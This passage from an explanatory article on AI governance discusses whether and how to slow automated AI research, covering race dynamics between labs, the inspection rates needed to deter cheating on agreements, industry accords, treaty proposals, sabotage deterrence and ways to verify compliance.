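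Supporters of pacing are most divided over the objection that advances would accumulate under a limit and allow a sudden jump when it was lifted. Suppose a government banned large training runs for a year, during which companies' stocks of chips grew 3.3-fold and their algorithms became three times as efficient. When the ban ended, a company could immediately train a model with about ten times the effective compute of its last one. People would have gained a year to study the old systems, but lost the chance to learn from intermediate ones. Leicht considers it a blunder to halt progress and then resume it from a worse position, and prefers to adjust its speed.

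Larsen and colleagues accept that almost every method of slowing down has this problem. A cap on perplexity leaves unused algorithms, a cap on research compute leaves chips that a company can switch back to research, and a waiting period leaves unused AI systems. But they argue that this accumulation does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They would still support Pachocki's limit, preferably together with a limit on algorithmic research, and governments could lift the restrictions gradually so that the delayed progress arrived in small steps.

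That answers the objection for rules that stay in force, but much less well for a pause that could end suddenly. Unused algorithms can also leak. If a company kept making discoveries but didn't use them, a competitor that had agreed to no limit could steal them and speed up its own progress.

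## Could rival companies and governments hold back together?

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead without making anyone much safer, because its rivals can carry on. This is the main reason a developer who thinks automated AI research is dangerous may still pursue it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's view that building AI too fast is reckless, but not building it gives up the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers.

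### Two rivals and one danger

An example with invented numbers shows when this reasoning holds. Two companies each decide whether to race to automate AI research or hold back. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both, winning safely is worth 100, and losing to the rival is worth 20. A company that races alone is sure to win. If both race or both hold back, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 60 on average.

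Each company that races also has some chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance is 10% and both race, they avoid catastrophe 81% of the time, so the expected value falls from 60 to about 49. The table shows what each choice is worth to one company.

| | 10% danger, rival holds back | 10% danger, rival races | 50% danger, rival holds back | 50% danger, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 18 | 60 | 10 |
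| Race | 90 | 49 | 50 | 15 |

When the danger is 10%, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both companies race and end up with 49 when they could have had 60 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Once the danger passes 40%, racing is no longer better if the rival holds back. At 50%, for example, each company does best by copying the other, so they could hold back together if each trusted the other to do it. Holding back is better even if the rival races only when the danger is above about 67%.

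Suppose one company believes the danger is 50% and its rival believes it is 10%. The rival will race regardless. The worried company then does slightly better by racing too, even though it believes the chance of a catastrophe is 75% if both race.

This result depends heavily on how bad losing would be. If the rival's victory were worth 60 instead of 20, a company facing a racing rival should race only if the danger were below 25%. In *The Race to What?* (2026), the debate coach and writer Stefan Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also asks why anyone assumes that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make such a lead decisive.

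The table treats the danger as fixed and the same for both companies. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the risk depends on how developers build it. If a careful company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its racing rival has a 50% chance, racing is worth 27 to the careful company and holding back is worth 10. But every developer can believe that it is the careful one and see the same reason to race.

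### Leads and cheating

A large lead changes what each side wants from an agreement. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both companies race or both hold back. With the danger at 10%, holding back together is worth 92 to the leader, slightly more than the 90 from racing alone. For the follower, holding back together is worth only 28, while racing alone is still worth 90. An agreement that keeps both sides in their current positions therefore suits the leader but not the follower, so the leader might have to offer something in return, such as access to its models.

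Either company could also sign an agreement and then race in secret. If the rival discovers this early enough to start racing as well, cheating at 10% danger is worth 49 instead of 90. For two equal companies, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of early discovery is high enough:

| Danger from each racing company | Chance of discovery needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 5% | 86% |
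| 10% | 72% |
| 20% | 48% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 40% or more | None |

So companies that think the danger is small need the strictest inspections but are the least likely to want them. Penalties would allow inspections to be less strict. At 10% danger, a penalty that left a caught cheater with only 20 would lower the required chance of discovery from 72% to 43%.

Cheating also has to be discovered quickly, because three months of secret research at ten times today's pace would put the cheater two and a half years ahead.

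### What the companies say and do

OpenAI openly aims to automate AI research. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of building an AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. The company announced the intern on schedule, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published a call for the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei feared a swarm of AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him. METR later estimated that Anthropic's own models were then improving about twice as fast as before.

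Anthropic had already explained in June why it wouldn't simply stop, though it wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing. In *The Lab Built to Slow AI Down*, Dace summarises its argument that an unverifiable pause by one company might hand the lead to the least cautious developers. saanyaojha notes in *The Capitalist's Conscience* that Anthropic wanted any pause to be verifiable and to cover companies in several countries.

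Critics suspect a commercial motive. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) points out that Anthropic's revenue would keep coming in while its competitors stood still. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry, and especially the company now winning, should set the pace. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

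In the example, a company that sincerely fears the danger would call for everyone to slow down while continuing to race. A leader would do the same to protect its position, so we can't infer a company's motive from this behaviour alone. Steps that a company takes alone and to its own disadvantage are better evidence. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees without waiting for its rivals, and later delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns. These steps show that companies will accept some disadvantage, but none of them required a company to give up the lead for long.

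Others want a firm ban. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous self-improvement is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". In October 2025 his institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Such a ban would remove the advantage of racing only if it also bound developers who disagreed with it.

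### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

The US government has opposed international limits. In February 2026, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* announced the country's "rejection of global governance" in favour of national control over AI. After Amodei's essay, President Trump said "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

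Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, argues that caution would not make the United States lose its lead. It describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one to two years behind America's while deploying AI faster in robots, drones and weapons. It also says the Chinese "don't really believe in" recursive self-improvement. That would make China less likely to race to automate AI research, though beliefs may have changed since then.

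A lead of this size leaves some room to slow down. If American companies progressed at half speed while Chinese companies kept their usual pace, a one-year lead would last two years and a two-year lead would last four. Theft of unused algorithms could end the lead sooner, but developers who rely partly on copying would also have less to copy if the leader slowed down. It therefore seems that American companies could slow down temporarily without losing their lead, but a slowdown that lasted a decade would need China's agreement.

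The leading American companies are only months apart, which makes it harder for any one of them to wait. But a single law could bind them all, so they don't need an agreement with each other. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, has called for a national law that would require testing and let the government block the most advanced models if they proved unsafe.

Heck also wants to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China. This could lengthen the American lead, making it easier for the US to slow down without falling behind. But it could also make China less willing to sign an agreement that preserved that lead.

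### What has been agreed

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start".

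The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for the controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They promised less about the board committees, which they "will aim to" have meet by the same date, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

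Other governments have made broader appeals. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

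| | Who has accepted it | What it commits them to | Does it limit automated AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Voluntary controls, audits and board oversight | No |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines | No |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Nothing yet; Britain wants it to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use | No limit proposed so far |
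| UN framework | Nobody yet | Nothing yet; Guterres wants countries to manage AI risks under independent oversight | No limit proposed so far |

Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* says the biggest question in the debate about slowing down is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. None of these efforts resolves that question. A company could fully comply with the White House Accord and still automate all of its research as fast as it liked.

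The accord could still make later limits easier. Its auditors might learn how to inspect a company, and the accord mentions that laws may eventually follow. Chan and colleagues recommend similar early steps between countries, such as sharing incident reports, agreeing to report early signs of an intelligence explosion, and running war games to see how governments might react to one. These steps don't require rivals to give up any research, so governments could try them before they trust each other enough for a treaty.

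### A treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a much stricter agreement, with a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor.

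At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a group of chips small enough to escape the rules couldn't easily break the training limit.

Better algorithms would weaken that limit. If efficiency tripled every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the limit after about four years. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Such a ban would cover much of what automated laboratories do, but would be far harder to enforce than a rule about large groups of chips. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for the agreement doesn't yet exist.

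The treaty would be a very serious mistake if the danger turned out to be small, because it would keep companies from building models as powerful as those they already have. Its supporters accept this restriction because they think the danger is very high. In the two-company example, people with that belief would hold back even without inspections. The treaty would still need inspections because other signatories might not share that belief.

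### Plan A and a delay until 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is the AI Futures Project's plan for a much longer delay, which would have to last thirteen years to reach 2040. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who co-wrote it, also proposed the 15% cap on research compute, which they expected to produce a delay of about a year.

Over such a long period, the pace of algorithmic progress would matter more than the original limit on chips. If efficiency tripled every year until 2040, one chip could do in less than two days a job that takes about 32,000 chips three months today. If restrictions on research held the improvement to 20% a year, the job would still take about 3,000 chips three months. Nobody knows whether efficiency could keep tripling for that long, but a plan that restricted only chips would depend on the assumption that it couldn't.

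A long delay would also have to survive changes of government. An agreement with a 95% chance of lasting through each year would have about a 51% chance of lasting thirteen years. An agreement that eventually failed could still be useful if people had used the time to learn how to control the systems that followed.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They argue that a state close to dominating the world through AI would face sabotage from rivals that feared the result. Rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and in the extreme case bomb data centres. Because each state would know this, none would bid for dominance. They call this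 "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

The proposal addresses the danger that a growing lead might provoke an attack, which would exist whether or not anyone had planned for it. Chan and colleagues want governments to clarify whether and how they would deter others from rapidly expanding automated AI research.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND question the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that states could see a rival's progress clearly enough or sabotage it reliably enough. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but an intelligence explosion might begin gradually in software. Even METR couldn't measure the speed-up at Anthropic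 precisely, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than METR did.

False alarms could therefore start a conflict. Suppose one suspicious project in twenty is a bid for dominance, and a spy agency correctly identifies 90% of the dangerous projects and 90% of the harmless ones. Only about a third of its alarms would be real, so a state that attacked after every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects. But if it waited for certainty, it might act too late.

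Even a modest risk of losing an expensive data centre to sabotage might lead a government to negotiate. But sabotaging buildings and chips can't remove an algorithm that researchers have already copied elsewhere. Fear of sabotage would also encourage states to hide their research and spread it over more sites, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

### What inspectors could check

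Chips are the easiest part of AI research to track. A few companies make nearly all of the most advanced ones, and large groups of them need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. With cooling and other equipment, 32,000 H100 chips use roughly 45 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes, while sixteen chips use less power than ten electric kettles.

Even if states know where each other's chips are, they may not know what the chips are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, examines how states could check this at sites with thousands of high-end chips without exposing each other's secrets. It describes six largely independent methods, so if one failed, another might still detect a violation. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on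 people, for example through whistleblower programmes. But much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined attempt to cheat.

Inspectors could check a random sample of a company's computing jobs instead of all of them. If 1% of the jobs broke the rules, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. This works only if the sample is drawn from jobs on all the company's chips and inspectors can recognise a forbidden job.

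Automated AI research makes both conditions harder to meet. An automated researcher runs on an existing model, as a customer service chatbot does, so the chips may look equally busy in both cases. Inspectors would have to read the model's output to tell the two apart. The experiments can be small enough to run on a few unregistered chips, and a discovery may fit into a short file or one person's memory.

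People inside the company may therefore be the best source of information about software progress, but automation would leave fewer of them. If each employee who knew about a violation had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, a violation known to a thousand employees would almost certainly be reported. If only fifty knew, the chance of a report would be about 39%. Governments that want to rely on whistleblowers would have to set up protections and reporting channels while companies still employ large research teams.
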